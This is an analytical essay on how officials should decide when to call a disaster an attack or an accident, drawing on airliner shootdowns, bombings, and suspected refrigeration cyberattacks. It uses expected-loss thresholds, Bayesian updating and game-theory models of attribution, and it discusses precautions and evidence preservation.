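Thompson had no motive to blame a stream rather than a terrorist. But when a government's own forces have hit an aircraft, blaming an accident protects the people giving the explanation.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 crashed minutes after taking off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were on alert for a counterattack. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. The Ukrainian embassy in Tehran repeated that explanation, then withdrew it the same day. On 9 January Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence from several sources indicated that an Iranian missile had shot down the plane, possibly by mistake. On 10 January the head of Iran's civil aviation authority, Ali Abedzadeh, said it was certain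 that no missile had hit the aircraft. The next morning Iran's armed forces admitted that they had shot it down after mistaking it for a hostile target.

The denial had lasted three days. Crowds in Tehran and other cities, including people who had been mourning a general killed by the Americans that week, turned on their own leaders. Evidence was also lost. Reporters who reached the site on 9 January found that bulldozers had been at work and most of the wreckage was gone. Iran did not have the flight recorders read until July, in Paris. In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice over the case.

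Some of the people who gave the false explanation may have believed it. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said afterwards that he had known on the first day that a missile had probably hit the aircraft, and that the civil aviation officials had not known. If that is true, Abedzadeh was not lying when he ruled out a missile. But he had not seen evidence that could rule one out, so his statement was premature whether or not he was sincere.

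Russia took far longer to admit its part in the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243. On 25 December 2024 the aircraft tried to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack, then flew across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan and crashed near Aktau. Thirty-eight of the 67 people aboard died. Russia's aviation regulator said early information suggested a bird strike, but survivors described bangs outside the aircraft, and photographs showed dozens of small holes in the tail. On 28 December President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, without saying what had caused it. He first acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the aircraft on 9 October 2025, more than nine months after the crash.

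On 29 December, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said that fire from the ground had damaged the aircraft, that he did not think it was deliberate, and that Russia had tried to cover it up. The national airline had already suspended flights to several Russian cities, and relations between the two governments were bad for most of the following year. Aliyev was ready from the beginning to accept that the shooting was a mistake, so an early admission would probably have harmed Russia much less than blaming a bird did.

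In the first days, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to discuss causes, saying nobody should speculate before the investigation had finished. An honest official with no information would say the same, so a listener can distinguish honest caution from evasion only by considering what the speaker is in a position to know. A health minister knows little on the first day of an outbreak, but an army knows within minutes whether it has fired a missile, so waiting for the investigators is a much weaker excuse for an army.

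### A pipeline in Turkey

Some famous examples of attacks mistaken for accidents may not have been attacks. The pipeline that carries Azerbaijani oil to the Mediterranean closed for about three weeks after an explosion and fire at Refahiye, in eastern Turkey, on 5 August 2008. Turkish officials blamed a malfunction, but the Kurdish militant group PKK claimed responsibility. Two days after the explosion, war broke out between Russia and Georgia, which the pipeline also crosses.

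In December 2014 Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley of Bloomberg reported a third explanation. Citing people familiar with the inquiry, they wrote that hackers had entered the network through the software of the pipeline's security cameras, shut down alarms, and raised the pressure in the pipe until it burst. They also reported that American intelligence officials suspected Russia. If this explanation had been right, the malfunction story would have hidden one of the first cyberattacks to cause an explosion, two years before Stuxnet became known, and operators of similar pipelines would have gone six years without knowing that they needed to protect themselves.

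Specialists in industrial control systems were sceptical. The report relied on unnamed sources, and nobody published logs, malicious code or any other technical evidence. In June 2015 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* disputed the account, reporting among other things that the cameras had not yet been installed when the pipeline exploded. Robert M. Lee, a security researcher who had at first thought the story plausible enough to study, then argued that the question was settled.

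The remaining explanations are a mechanical fault or an ordinary bomb. If the PKK was telling the truth, Turkish officials missed an attack, though not the one Bloomberg described. Militant groups also claim responsibility for accidents to get publicity, so the PKK's claim alone is weak evidence. The hacking story still appears in lists of early cyberattacks, where readers may take it as proof that officials overlook them.

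### The freezers on American military bases

In late August 2026, freezers and refrigerators failed within days of one another at commissaries, the grocery stores on American military bases. Staff at Fort Huachuca in Arizona reported that every freezer had gone into defrost mode while the power was on, spoiling the frozen food. DysruptionHub's *Military commissary refrigeration failures raise cyber questions* (2026) counted public reports from at least 12 stores in nine states.

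On 28 August the Defense Department said it was aware of "a possible refrigeration disruption" at military commissaries, but did not call it an accident. Seck (2026), in *DoD confirms ‘refrigeration disruption’ at military commissaries*, reported that the department would not say whether it was investigating the failures as linked. Earlier that day, the blogger M. Elizabeth (2026) had argued in *I Think the Military Commissary Freezers Were Hacked* that there was "a nonzero chance" of a hack.

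So many stores lost refrigeration in the same week that the failures almost certainly had a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the agency's 235 stores loses its refrigeration this badly once every two years, and that the failures are independent. About two stores would fail in an average week, and the chance of 12 or more failing in the same week would be about five in a million. But the common cause could as easily have been a faulty software update or a maintenance contractor's mistake as an intruder. The agency's records show that one contractor had monitored refrigeration alarms centrally for stores across the country, though DysruptionHub could not establish whether the affected stores shared any equipment.

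On 11 October hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators across France, which made it more likely that the August freezer failures at military bases were also an attack. The French authorities later put the damage at around 700 stores and at least 15 fires (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). By 29 October the Pentagon was treating the August failures as a suspected hack (Satter, Vicens and Stewart, 2026, *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say*). The next day DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers* that officials suspected hackers linked to Iran, with which the United States had been at war since February.

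France went further and on 9 November publicly blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It cited Farsi text left in the attackers' tools, and infrastructure they had also used to scout other industrial equipment. Its foreign ministry summoned the Iranian ambassador. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) reports that the announcement came minutes after Reuters revealed the investigators' private suspicions. The French accusation concerned only the October attacks and does not settle the American case. *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026) notes that at the end of October officials had published no forensic evidence that anyone had broken into the American stores' controllers, and nobody had established whether they were the make that hackers attacked in France.

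The American failures came about six weeks before the French ones. If the same hackers were responsible for both, a warning in September might have helped by leading some shopkeepers to disconnect their controllers from the internet. American agencies issued one on 5 November, ten weeks after the first American failures and about four weeks after the French ones. It cautioned that attackers could force units into continuous heating and defrost cycles, according to *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (Matishak, 2026).

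An earlier warning might not have achieved much. Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of the refrigeration controllers the hackers attacked, said that many of the affected units ran outdated software or had passed the end of their supported lives. Owners who had ignored years of updates might have ignored a warning too. In early November a second wave of hacking reached more than 100 businesses in at least 11 European countries, including three sites of France's national blood service, even though the October attacks had been widely reported. The possible loss of evidence is more worrying. Technicians had most of the American stores selling frozen food again within days, but a technician who thinks he is fixing a fault has no reason to copy a controller's memory before resetting it. Nobody has said publicly whether evidence was lost this way.

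### A correct call, two months after 11 September

American Airlines Flight 587 took off from Kennedy airport on the morning of 12 November 2001 and crashed a few minutes later on a residential street in Queens. All 260 people aboard died, along with five on the ground. The crash looked very much like terrorism. New York's airports closed, fighter aircraft patrolled overhead, and many viewers assumed the attacks had resumed.

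Marion Blakey, who chaired the NTSB, said that day that all the available information pointed to an accident, and she was right. In October 2004 the board found that the tail fin had broken off because the first officer had worked the rudder pedals too hard after the aircraft met the wake of a Boeing 747. The board also blamed the sensitivity of the rudder controls and the airline's training.

In the first hours, investigators had little to go on except the absence of signs of an attack. Intelligence agencies knew of no specific threat, nobody credible had claimed responsibility, and the crew had not reported a hijacking. That was weak evidence, since the crews of Pan Am 103 and TWA Flight 800 had sent no distress calls either. The physical evidence was better, but ambiguous. Searchers pulled the tail fin out of Jamaica Bay, well short of the main wreckage, so the aircraft had begun to break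 up in the air, which either a bomb or a structural failure could have caused. Witnesses were no help. Just over half of the 349 accounts the NTSB later compiled described a fire in the air before the aircraft hit the ground.

The cockpit voice recorder, which searchers recovered the same day, was much stronger evidence. By the following day investigators could report that they had heard no intruder and no explosion on it, but had heard the airframe rattling and the crew talking about the wake of another aircraft. Hijackers who reach the cockpit are audible on such a recording, and a bomb usually leaves a distinctive sound at the very end, so by then it was reasonable to say "this looks like an accident." Judged by what she knew, Blakey's statement on the first day was somewhat premature. She tied it to the information then available, which allowed her to change her mind, but most of that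 information was about what nobody had seen or heard. She would probably have said the same thing that afternoon if a bomb had been in the hold.

Blakey's statement also reduced safety very little, because she was not asking anyone to relax. The FBI was at the scene, and the airports reopened only after the authorities were satisfied that no other aircraft was in danger. If she had been wrong, her statement would not have delayed the police by even a day. In the South Tower, by contrast, the reassurance was itself an instruction to stay.

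In civil aviation, officials who call a crash an accident early are usually right, because bombs and missiles bring down few airliners. Anyone who counted only the notorious cases would conclude the opposite, because correct calls attract little attention. The one on Flight 587 is far less well known than the claim about the stream in North Carolina, and most are more obscure still. Typically, an official says that there is no sign of foul play, a final report agrees a year later, and few people besides the families and the industry read it. Writers who collect mistakes choose cases like Metrojet Flight 9268, which a bomb destroyed over Sinai in 2015. Egyptian officials said for months afterwards that they had no evidence of terrorism.

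The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits attacks that are still thought to be accidents. The salmonella poisoning in The Dalles was exposed as an attack because a guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. If he had kept quiet, the outbreak might still be attributed to poor hand-washing.

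## How sure to be before naming a cause

An official can name a cause without being certain, but needs to be much more than half sure. How sure depends on the harm each wrong call would do and the harm of saying "we do not know yet". With rough numbers for those harms, we can calculate how probable a cause must be before naming it does less harm, on average, than leaving it open. The harms and probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but the calculations show which of them an official should worry about most.

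### Two answers, then three

Let p be the probability that the event was an attack. Suppose that wrongly calling it an attack does 100 units of harm, wrongly calling it an accident does 60, and a correct call does none. Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The first is larger because a wrong attack call can lead to reprisals that nobody can undo.

If p is the probability that the event was an attack, an official who says "attack" will be wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such events, is then 100 × (1 − p). The expected harm of saying "accident" is 60 × p. The two are equal when p is 0.625, so an official who had to choose between them should say "attack" above that figure and "accident" below it.

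This leads to an odd result for the official imagined earlier, who thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely. The average harm is 40 from saying "attack" and 36 from saying "accident", so by this reasoning the official should announce an accident while believing that it was probably an attack. Both choices are bad, so the official needs a third option.

A statement that leaves the cause open also does some harm. It leaves room for rumours, and after an attack it may make people less careful than they should be. Suppose this harm is 10 if the event was an attack and 5 if it was an accident.

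| What the official says | Cost if it was an attack | Cost if it was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | 0 | 100 |
| "Accident" | 60 | 0 |
| "We do not know yet" | 10 | 5 |

If p is the probability that the disaster was an attack, the expected loss is 100(1 − p) from saying "attack", 60p from saying "accident", and 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p, from leaving the cause open. Saying "attack" has the lowest expected loss when p is above 95/105, or about 0.90, and saying "accident" has the lowest when p is below 5/55, or about 0.09. Between these thresholds, the official should leave the cause open. At 60 per cent, the expected loss is 8 from leaving the cause open, 40 from saying "attack" and 36 from saying "accident".

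The upper threshold does not move much when the harm assigned to a wrong attack call changes. Doubling that harm to 200 raises the threshold to 0.95, and halving it to 50 lowers it to 0.82. The harm assigned to a wrong accident call does not affect the upper threshold, because an official who is 90 per cent sure of an attack is not considering announcing an accident. The danger of missing an attack is therefore a reason to investigate, protect people and avoid saying "accident", but not a reason to say "attack".

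The harm from leaving the cause open after a real attack matters much more. If the authorities are quietly protecting people in the meantime, that harm might fall from 10 to 2, and the open band widens to between about 0.08 and 0.98. If a second attack is likely and people could avoid it once they knew, the harm might rise to 40, and the band narrows to between about 0.20 and 0.70. The official should still be 70 per cent sure before saying "attack". The band would close only if the harm reached 57, almost as much as the harm from wrongly calling an attack an accident.

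Leaving the cause open does little harm on the first evening, but it does more as weeks pass and people begin to suspect that investigators are hiding something. Still, it is much easier to announce an attack later than to withdraw an accusation. Waiting is therefore most valuable when good evidence is about to arrive, as it was after Flight 587, when searchers recovered the cockpit voice recorder on the day of the crash. Officials should reconsider whether to name a cause whenever the evidence or the danger changes.

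### Where the probability comes from

The rule is useless without a value for p. The usual way to get one is to start from a prior, the probability of attack before anyone has looked at evidence from the event, and adjust it as evidence comes in.

Priors come mostly from the record of similar events. For Flight 800, the FBI counted ten airline bombings over 14 years, and about three fuel-tank explosions would be expected in the same period. If nothing else could have destroyed the aircraft, those figures give a prior of 77 per cent for a bomb. That was ample reason to send the FBI, but it is below 90 per cent even on an assumption that favours a bomb.

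The probability of a given cause depends heavily on which events count as similar. Bombs cause a tiny share of all airliner crashes, but a much larger share of crashes in which the aircraft breaks up in flight without a distress call. Current circumstances matter too. Flight 752 crashed while Iranian air defences were on alert, so a shootdown was far more likely than on an ordinary morning.

Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 5 per cent, and investigators then find a clue that is eight times as likely after an attack as after an accident. Among 1,000 events with this prior, 50 would be attacks and 950 would be accidents. If the clue turns up in 80 per cent of the attacks and 10 per cent of the accidents, it will turn up in 40 attacks and 95 accidents, so only 40 of the 135 events with the clue, or about 30 per cent, are attacks. Odds give the same result more quickly, since prior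 odds of 1 to 19 multiplied by eight are 8 to 19.

Strong evidence has therefore moved the official's estimate from just below the open band to a point inside it, still far from the upper threshold. Reaching that threshold from a prior of 5 per cent would take evidence about 180 times more likely after an attack than after an accident. If the clues are independent, a second one as strong as the first would raise the probability to about 77 per cent, and a third would raise it to 96 per cent. Three newspapers quoting the same detective count as one clue. Similarly, a single source of contamination, such as the police dog exercise, could have produced all three finds of explosive traces on Flight 800, although they looked like mounting evidence.

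Evidence can also lower the probability. If undamaged metal around the traces were ten times more likely without a bomb than with one, finding it would lower the probability of a bomb on Flight 800 from a prior of 77 per cent to 25 per cent.

### Why a vivid clue misleads

People tend to ask how well a clue fits an attack and forget to ask how often it would also appear after an accident. A streak of light before an explosion fits a missile well, but just over half the witness accounts of Flight 587 described a fire in the air, and no bomb or missile was involved in that crash. If witnesses report fire in the sky after most crashes of this kind, their reports should hardly change the odds of an attack.

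The political scientist Rose McDermott explains in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that when nobody knows how common a kind of event is, people judge its likelihood by its similarity to a familiar case, or by how easily an example comes to mind. They also assume that large effects have large causes, so they suspect a hostile state more readily than a lone hacker. Leaders then "seize" on early information and "freeze" on the judgement they form from it, so later evidence has less effect than it should.

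In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq when the Defense Department found intruders in its networks. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it found that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

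Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue in *Can you have it both ways?* that the victims of an unclaimed attack are more likely than outsiders to be angry, and that angry people want someone to blame and feel certain on limited evidence. Their experiment, in which 402 people read about a fictional terrorist attack, supported this. A made-up story probably provokes much less anger than a real bombing, so the experiment may understate the effect. The findings suggest that a government should ask an ally with access to the same evidence for a second opinion before it accuses anyone.

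### Fifty-five hours after Kerman

On 3 January 2024 two bombs killed more than 90 people in Kerman, in south-eastern Iran, among crowds commemorating Qassem Soleimani, the general a US drone strike had killed four years earlier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, J.D. Maddox, a former CIA branch chief, counted 55 hours and 25 minutes before a news organisation authoritatively attributed the attack to the Islamic State group. His count seems to end with a Reuters report, carried in Al Arabiya's *US intelligence confirms ISIS’ Afghanistan branch behind Iran blasts* (2024). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that intercepted communications identified the group's Afghan branch.

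Maddox argues that such a delay "invites disaster" because it gives attackers and their sympathisers time to shift the blame and provoke reprisals against innocent people. During those hours, at least one senior Iranian official blamed Israel and called for revenge. A social media account that claimed expertise in open-source intelligence reported that Iran's supreme leader had ordered the military to stand down, and nearly 700,000 people had viewed the post by the end of the first day. Maddox wants the United States to be able to identify attackers quickly and tell the public through a trusted source.

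The bombers may have been counting on this confusion. Aaron Zelin, who studies jihadist groups, said in *Islamic State group claims responsibility for suicide bombings in Iran* (Gambrell and Mroue, 2024) that the group probably hoped Iran would strike Israel and widen the war in Gaza. If so, each hour of uncertainty about the culprit helped the group. In terms of the loss table, Maddox is arguing that the loss from leaving the question open after a real attack can be far greater than 10. He may well be right about a region close to war.

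Kerman is weaker support for naming a cause quickly than it first appears, because the quickest answers were wrong. New Lines Magazine's *The Curious Case of the Kerman Attacks* reports that Iranian state media suggested terrorism within minutes, and that the first official to comment, the interior minister Ahmad Vahidi, blamed the United States on television. State media said that somebody had set off the bombs remotely, then that there had been two suicide bombers. The correct answer took 55 hours, but the delay would have mattered less if nobody had already given a wrong one.

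On the first day, careful officials also gave useful information about the bombings near Soleimani's grave. A senior American official told reporters that the method resembled earlier Islamic State attacks and called this "our going assumption at the moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bombings near Soleimani’s grave likely a terrorist attack in ISIS mold*. John Kirby, of the National Security Council, said there was no indication that Israel was involved. Both statements were correct, and the first would have been easy to withdraw.

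A faster attribution also probably would not have changed what Iran did. The group claimed the bombings the next day, and on 5 January Iran's own intelligence ministry said it had found traces of the group. But the commander of the Revolutionary Guards told mourners that these jihadists acted only as mercenaries for American and Israeli interests, the Atlantic Council reported. In mid-January, when Iran's leaders already had the right answer, the Guards fired missiles at an alleged Israeli intelligence base in Iraq and at unrelated jihadists in Syria. They wrote "Kerman" on the missiles sent to Syria, according to Terrorism Monitor's *Iran Attacks Non-ISKP Targets in Retaliation for Kerman Bombing*. The strike in Iraq was probably also revenge for Israeli attacks on Iranian commanders, so it is hard to tell how much the wrong accusation contributed.

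Nobody seriously doubted that the explosions at Kerman were an attack, but who had carried them out was uncertain. Naming a culprit needs a separate threshold. An official who is 98 per cent sure that an event was an attack, and 70 per cent sure that a particular group was responsible if it was one, is only about 69 per cent sure that the group attacked. That official can announce a bombing immediately and say that nobody yet knows who the bombers were.

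### Reasons to wait

At a 2009 workshop, American intelligence officials considered how to identify who was behind a nuclear attack on the United States. *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes from the declassified report. The report predicted that leaders would have to respond faster than forensic scientists and detectives could work, and that this would lead people to settle on "the usual suspects". It warned about "hot cognition", or analysis by distressed people, who may fill gaps in the evidence with emotion. It expressed confidence that the agencies would eventually identify the attackers, but was "far less confident" of rapid success and accepted that a definitive answer might never come.

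Maddox and the workshop agree that leaders will be under pressure to act before the evidence is ready. Maddox's remedy is to speed up the evidence, but until it arrives faster, officials can act sooner only by lowering the standard of proof. A government that might retaliate with nuclear weapons should set the cost of wrongly calling an event an attack far above 100. At 10,000, with the other costs unchanged, the upper threshold would be 0.999.

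Governments sometimes wait even when they are practically certain. On 13 April 2018 Dutch officers caught four members of Russia's military intelligence service in a car full of hacking equipment, parked beside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Dutch government expelled the men but said nothing in public until 4 October. Egloff and Smeets explain that the delay allowed the government to coordinate with others and choose when to speak. It could then show reporters the men's passports, their equipment and a receipt for the taxi they had taken from their barracks to Moscow airport. Unlike officials after a crash, the Dutch could wait because the public did not know that anything had happened.

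Egloff and Smeets argue that before a government accuses another state of a cyberattack, it should consider what it wants the accusation to achieve as well as how certain it is. Its aim might be to deter the attacker, set a standard of acceptable behaviour, or get potential victims to repair their systems. They quote Anne Neuberger, then at the National Security Agency, as saying that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. A correct attack call can therefore bring a benefit, which the loss table leaves out by giving such a call a value of zero.

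A correct accusation can also do harm. It may reveal how the government found out, and the government may lose a source as a result. It may prejudice any later trial, and the publicity may suit the attacker. Egloff and Smeets imagine the Islamic State briefly blocking some British government websites, in which case a public accusation would make a minor nuisance look like a serious threat. They also warn that a government that keeps quiet for years may seem to accept the behaviour. Most of these considerations have little bearing on whether to call a crash an accident.

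### How attackers and rivals respond

In the loss table, the event is already over, but a public accusation also affects what other people do next. Two game-theory models, in which each player chooses the best response to the others, help explain how.

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blame game" between a victim and an attacker who may or may not be vulnerable to blame. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain, g. Blaming one that is not vulnerable brings a loss, C, because the victim looks weak or suffers retaliation. Doing nothing also brings a loss, n, mainly from public anger. A victim who does not know which kind of attacker it faces should assign blame only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is greater than (C − n)/(g + C).

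If C is 100, g is 20 and n is 10, that probability must be above 75 per cent. If public anger raises n to 40, 50 per cent is enough. Public anger can therefore make blame the better choice even when the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker. Edwards and colleagues think this happened in 2016, when the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic Party although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

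Unlike the threshold in the loss table, this one concerns whether blame would hurt the attacker, so a government that knows exactly who attacked it can still do better to keep quiet. Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Edwards and colleagues think this was reasonable, since Syria could not have punished Israel and blaming it would have made Syria look powerless.

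In the model, wrongly calling a disaster an attack can also start a conflict. If a country harmed by an accident or a third party blames a rival and retaliates, the rival must decide whether to hit back. Two countries that would both have preferred peace can end up attacking each other, each in retaliation.

Baliga and colleagues model a defender who sees an imperfect signal and must decide whether to retaliate, and against which of several possible attackers. The signal can produce false alarms, undetected attacks and misidentified attackers. These correspond closely to wrongly calling an accident an attack, wrongly calling an attack an accident, and blaming the wrong attacker. The defender should retaliate only if the suspect's probability of guilt is above a cutoff. If retaliating is worth a quarter of the extra cost of hitting an innocent party, the cutoff is 75 per cent.

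In this model, when one country becomes more aggressive, the defender is more inclined to blame it for any new attack, so other countries run less risk and attack more often. Alexander Wolitzky, who helped develop the model, told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity". Attackers can exploit this by imitating a likely suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An official who habitually blames the usual enemy will therefore sometimes be wrong, and will also help attackers who pose as that enemy.

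Baliga and colleagues also found that better evidence can make attacks more frequent. In one example, a suspicious signal appears after three-quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. The defender retaliates often enough after the signal to hold the probability of an attack down to one in four. Then the defender learns to recognise code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. A suspicious signal without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender is less willing to retaliate. The attacker knows this, and the probability of an attack rises to one in three.

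The result depends on attackers knowing what evidence the defender has, and the model concerns retaliation, not public statements. Still, it gives officials a reason not to promise publicly that they will call something an attack only if they find one particular kind of proof, such as explosive residue. Bombers might then try to avoid leaving any. Accidents don't pose this problem, because their causes don't change in response to what officials say.

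An alliance that refuses to respond to an attack until every member agrees may make an attack more likely. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models alliances that vote on whether to respond. In the model, an adversary attacks whenever the chance of a response is below B/(B + C), where B is its gain from attacking without a response and C is its loss if there is one. If the loss would be four times the gain, the adversary attacks when the chance of a response is below 20 per cent. A voting rule strict enough to prevent every mistaken response could push the chance below that.

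These findings do not mean that officials should accuse people sooner. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an earlier essay by Baliga and his co-authors, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. That fits well with a wide open band, as long as everyone expects a firm response once the evidence is in. Both models are theoretical, though, and the real cases used to illustrate them are much weaker support than a test against a full record of attacks and responses.

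### Where the rule fails

A false accusation may lead to the deaths of foreigners in an air strike, and a false reassurance may lead to the deaths of commuters at home. Arithmetic can't settle how to weigh these against each other, and lost trust is even harder to compare with either. An official can partly get around this by asking how many times worse it would be to announce an attack that never happened than to stay silent for now about a real one. If the answer is about ten times, the odds of an attack should be at least ten to one, or 91 per cent, before the official announces one. But if a false accusation might start a war, the answer depends almost entirely on how likely the war is, and people can disagree about that by a factor of a hundred.

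The speaker may also bear only some of the harm. Suppose a wrong attack call would do a minister a harm of 30, since the worst of it falls on other people, and a wrong accident call a harm of 60. Appearing not to know would do the minister a harm of 15 after an attack and 10 after an accident. This minister does best to say "attack" whenever its probability is above 57 per cent, although the threshold that serves the public is 90 per cent. McDermott similarly argues that a leader who feels unable to appear inactive after a cyberattack may treat every intrusion as the worst case. Other speakers have reason to favour "accident", such as an army that has just shot down an airliner. The rule cannot correct for this, so somebody other than the person with the most to lose should set the thresholds, preferably before an event.

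The probability may be impossible to defend, because two competent analysts can start from different sets of past events and reach 30 and 80 per cent for the same crash. Often they don't need to agree, because at either figure the official should say the cause is still open. If one says 80 and the other 95, the disagreement matters, because 95 would be high enough to name a cause. The official should then keep saying the cause is open and ask what evidence would bring the analysts to agree.

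Officials should also discount their own confidence. If an agency is right only 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 95 per cent certain, its 95 should count as 80, well below the upper threshold. Knowing about a bias does little to remove it, so McDermott recommends training leaders in simulations with immediate feedback and setting out the options side by side when they decide. Few agencies can check their accuracy on real disasters, since each sees only a handful and may wait years to learn the cause.

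## Protecting people and evidence before a cause is named

Before they can name a cause, officials have to decide whether the next aircraft can take off. That decision belongs to the first of four steps, which work best in a fixed order: prevent a repeat, preserve evidence to the standard a criminal court would want, tell the security services privately, and settle which agency leads. Preventing a repeat comes first because a second disaster can't be undone, and preserving evidence comes next because it starts to disappear within hours. An argument over who leads can usually go on for a few days without much harm.

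### Stopping flights from Sharm el-Sheikh

Metrojet Flight 9268, a Russian Airbus A321, left the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh for St Petersburg on 31 October 2015. It broke up over the Sinai desert 23 minutes later, killing all 224 people aboard. The Islamic State group claimed responsibility the same day, before anyone had examined the wreckage.

Four days after the crash, Britain held its airliners on the ground at Sharm el-Sheikh while specialists reviewed the airport's security, then advised against all but essential air travel there, which stopped British flights. In the Foreign Office's *Foreign Secretary statement about Sharm el Sheikh travel advice*, Philip Hammond said there was a "significant possibility" that an explosive device had caused the crash. He left the official threat level for the resort unchanged because the suspected weakness was at the airport. The next day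 the transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, told Parliament that the government still could not be certain of the cause and that some of its information was too sensitive to describe. His statement, published as the UK government's *Aviation security* (2015), raised the possibility of temporarily handling luggage differently. Airlines soon began flying people home with only hand luggage and sending their suitcases separately, which protected passengers from a bomb in the hold.

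Russia suspended its flights to Egypt on 6 November. DW's *Putin halts Russia flights to Egypt* (2015) noted that neither Russia nor Egypt had confirmed a cause. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, had recommended the suspension that day, saying that flights should stop until investigators established the true causes. His reason was more neutral than Hammond's because it rested on the cause being unknown and did not mention a bomb. But TASS's *Russian Federal Security Service chief calls for suspending all Russian flights* reported that he was speaking to the National Anti-Terror Committee, and that setting made the suspicion of an attack fairly clear.

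On 17 November, Bortnikov said that investigators had found traces of foreign-made explosive on the wreckage and on passengers' belongings, and that the crash was "unequivocally" a terrorist act. Egypt's civil aviation minister said the same day that there was no evidence of a crime. Egypt was in an awkward position because it was leading the investigation and was also responsible for the airport that might have let a bomb through. Even so, according to Al Arabiya's *Russia says bomb downed jet, Egypt cites no evidence* (2015), it was now searching every bag, passenger and member of staff at its airports. The interior ministry explained that it had considered all possible causes, including a terrorist attack. That was a good justification for the precaution, whatever one thinks of the aviation minister's denial.

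### What the precaution cost

Egypt's tourism minister estimated that the British and Russian flight suspensions would cost the country $280 million a month (Reuters, *Egypt stands to lose $280m a month from flight suspensions*, 2015). By the end of February, the prime minister put the loss since the crash at up to $1.3 billion (Reuters, *Egypt tourism revenues down $1.3bn*, 2016). Tourism brought in $500 million in the first quarter of 2016, down from $1.5 billion a year earlier (Reuters, *Egypt tourism revenue down 66 pct in Q1 2016*, 2016). Nobody can say how much of this drop the suspensions caused, because Russia publicly confirmed a bomb within three weeks of the crash, and many holidaymakers would have cancelled without any official advice.

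If a mechanical fault had destroyed the aircraft, the flight suspension would have lost Egypt hundreds of millions of dollars for very little benefit. The suspension could still have been right, because a precaution can be justified at a much lower probability of attack than naming a cause requires. How low depends on what the precaution costs and how many lives it might save.

Suppose an official on 4 November thought a bomb 60 per cent likely, and that if there had been one, the chance of a second getting aboard another airliner within a month was 20 per cent, because the bomber's accomplice might still have been working at the airport. With 200 people on each aircraft, stopping flights for that month would save 24 lives on average. At $280 million in lost revenue, that is about $12 million a life, close to what American transport officials will accept when they decide whether a safety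 rule is worth its cost. Once the airport has tightened its checks and the chance of a second bomb has fallen to 5 per cent, the figure rises to about $47 million. (Lost revenue overstates the loss, since hotels with no guests also spend less and the tourists spend their money somewhere else.) The case for a suspension is therefore strongest in the first days and weakens as cheaper measures reduce the risk.

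Britain kept its restriction on flights to Sharm El-Sheikh for nearly four years. The government lifted it on 22 October 2019, crediting better security procedures at the airport (*Government lifts restrictions on flights to Sharm El-Sheikh*, 2019). Russian flights to Cairo resumed in 2018, but flights to the Red Sea resorts did not resume until 2021. A government that imposes a precaution on suspicion would do well to announce a review date and what would end the precaution, such as an inspection of baggage screening.

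### Evidence that a court would accept

Safety investigators and police want different things from the same wreckage. A safety investigator may want to cut a valve open that afternoon, but a prosecutor has to show who found it, who has held it since and that nobody altered it, because a defence lawyer will ask. Keeping those records from the first hour means some unnecessary paperwork if the cause turns out to be a worn seal, but without them a prosecution may fail if the cause was a bomb.

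American rules protect the evidence from a plane crash before anyone knows whether it was an accident or an attack. Under the NTSB's regulations, an airline must preserve the wreckage, cargo and records until the agency takes them over. Nobody may move wreckage except to reach injured or trapped people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and whoever moves it should, if possible, sketch, describe and photograph its original position. The NTSB also decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

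The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) keeps flight recorders and physical evidence in the safety investigator's custody even when a judicial inquiry is under way. The investigator must be able to trace where each item has been, and a judicial official may accompany the items to the laboratory. If a test might alter or destroy something, the investigator needs the judicial authorities' agreement, but may go ahead if they have not given it within two weeks at most, so prosecutors can't stall the safety inquiry indefinitely.

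Witness statements are harder to share. The same regulation bars anyone from using what people tell safety investigators for anything but the safety investigation, unless the competent national authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to current and future investigations. Police who may need a statement for a trial should therefore interview the witness themselves. Witnesses then have to give their account twice, but they can still speak freely to safety investigators.

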